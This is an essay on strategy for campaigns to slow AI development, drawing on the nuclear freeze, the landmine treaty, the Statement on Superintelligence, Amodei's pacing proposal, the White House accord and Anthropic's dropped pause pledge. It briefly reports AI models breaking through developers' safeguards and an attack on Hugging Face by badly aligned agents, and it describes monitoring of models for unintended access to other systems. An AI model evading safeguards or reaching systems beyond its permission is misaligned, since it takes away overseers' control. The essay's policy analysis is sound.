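The American nuclear freeze campaign had one demand, which the researcher Randall Forsberg set out in 1980: the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support it without understanding missile ranges or warhead counts. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched in New York, and that year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

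The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it, and the movement declined.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles. Some historians give the peace movement part of the credit, while others emphasise Gorbachev's role or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The freeze campaign is good evidence that a simple demand can win public support, but weak evidence that this support can get the demand met.

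Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to seek a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed one in December 1997. Canada had invited willing governments in 1996 to negotiate the treaty outside the usual UN forum, where any state could block agreement. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The campaign opposed any exceptions, the other governments refused to grant them, and the United States did not sign.

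Refusing to make an exception for Korea in the mine ban treaty seems to show the benefit of giving up alternatives, since an exception would have encouraged other states to ask for their own. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but the treaty could still do a lot of good without them because each state that gave up mines made some people safer. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, so its supporters would need to accept an exception rather than lose either country.

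The ban also depended on circumstances. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up mines, but in 2025 they decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Even a demand that fails may make smaller measures look reasonable by comparison. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, a more radical one in the same movement. The moderate group gained support when the radical group used extreme tactics, because it seemed less radical by contrast. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

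That result suggests that a call to ban superintelligence may do little on its own to make AI licensing look moderate, as some people hope it will. Extreme tactics might help the moderates, but in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

Research on a real protest found a small benefit to moderates. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive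 of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

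The signatories are unusually varied. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, several religious leaders, Prince Harry, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

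In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95 per cent could include people who want America to get there first under better rules, or who have no opinion.

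The statement has broad support partly because of what it leaves open. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, commenting on it, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Both can support a prohibition today, but they might well disagree about lifting it if researchers found a convincing safety method.

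The statement doesn't commit its signatories to any action or name a body to enforce the ban. In March 2023, the same institute called for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

Politicians have since taken up a similar demand. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The statement may have helped make such a bill possible, but the bill followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke through their developers' safeguards, and these probably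 had more to do with its timing.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he believes that even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk.

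The essay proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. This is more a call for a slower pace than a bet on an endgame. Amodei still rejects a complete halt because he thinks it would be infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

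The reaction shows how a focal point can work and what its limits are. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman copied the step that was specific and could be taken by OpenAI alone. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

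Other critics pointed to Anthropic's own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in that position might benefit from rules that held its competitors back. But this doesn't show that the rules would be bad, and it is a weaker objection to an evaluator who reports on Anthropic itself.

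Anthropic carried out much of its commitment. In October it gave office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because AI companies still want to protect their intellectual property.

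In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay was only partial because smaller experiments continued.

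Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Amodei suggested a law might require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long. That is reasonable for a company that fears falling behind, but it shows how little one company will do alone. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even the longer wait is too short.

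By the end of 30 November, people who wanted to slow AI down had three prominent proposals to choose from. Amodei wanted safety requirements and speed limits. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Casar renewed his call for a ban. If supporters think a united campaign would have a 70 per cent chance of success, and that it is equally likely to form around any of the three proposals, then each proposal has only about a 23 per cent chance. That is well below the 40 per cent needed for people to join.

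But the proposals are partly compatible. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, and Amodei has outlined some possible rules. Supporters of both proposals could work on the rules together while disagreeing about whether development should stop in the meantime.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will review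 the results.

The accord names no endgame and does not slow anyone down. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Still, it led to specific deadlines within about nine weeks. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, has also said it is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

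The accord is evidence that powerful actors agree more readily when nobody asks them to choose an endgame, but it also required them to give up very little, and we can't tell which mattered more. Planners who think common measures are enough will see it as a useful beginning. Those who expect a halt to be necessary can reply that companies could meet every deadline and still race to superintelligence.

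### Polarisation and failure

A clear demand gives opponents something definite to attack, and voters may judge it by who supports it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When he told them which party supported it, they mostly followed their own party, almost regardless of the policy's content.

AI has so far divided Americans less than many other issues. A poll reported by the Future of Life Institute found that nearly 70 per cent of voters, including 70 per cent of Republicans, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. But voters who support oversight may not support a ban, and both sponsors of the ban bill are on the left. If Republicans come to see a ban as a cause of the left, they may also oppose chip tracking or incident reports they would otherwise have accepted.

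A campaign that fails may find it harder to get people to listen next time, particularly if it has predicted disaster by a certain date. But the Future of Life Institute assembled a much broader coalition two years after its 2023 letter failed to stop AI training. Campaigners can protect themselves against this risk by saying what they would count as progress short of their goal, though opponents may then offer only that.

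### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

An organisation gains credibility by making it hard to change course, but it may later have good reason to change. Anthropic faced this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it removed that promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

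Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company could achieve some of the old policy's strongest protections alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and public safety goals.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the greater openness. But he told Time magazine that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

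Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise, though its argument about competitors is serious. A pledge to pause is most useful when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to drop it. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value by pausing but only 3, in reputation, by breaking its promise. It will break the promise, and competitors who know this won't rely on it. A legal penalty of 20 would lead it to keep the promise, as would an agreement under which its competitors paused too, if that reduced the loss from pausing to 2.

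A conditional promise can be more credible than an unconditional one, even though it sounds weaker. If Anthropic had promised to pause only if its main competitors did, it would have had less reason to drop the pledge. But such a promise has no effect until competitors make it too, and someone must be able to verify that they have paused.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company may hold back even without a binding promise, but without one the decision is entirely up to the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover this or why it would then stop.

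Amodei now wants Congress to make safety rules binding on everyone. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, doubts that Anthropic means it. Common Dreams reports his complaint that the only federal bill the company has backed, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. To test Anthropic's position, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.
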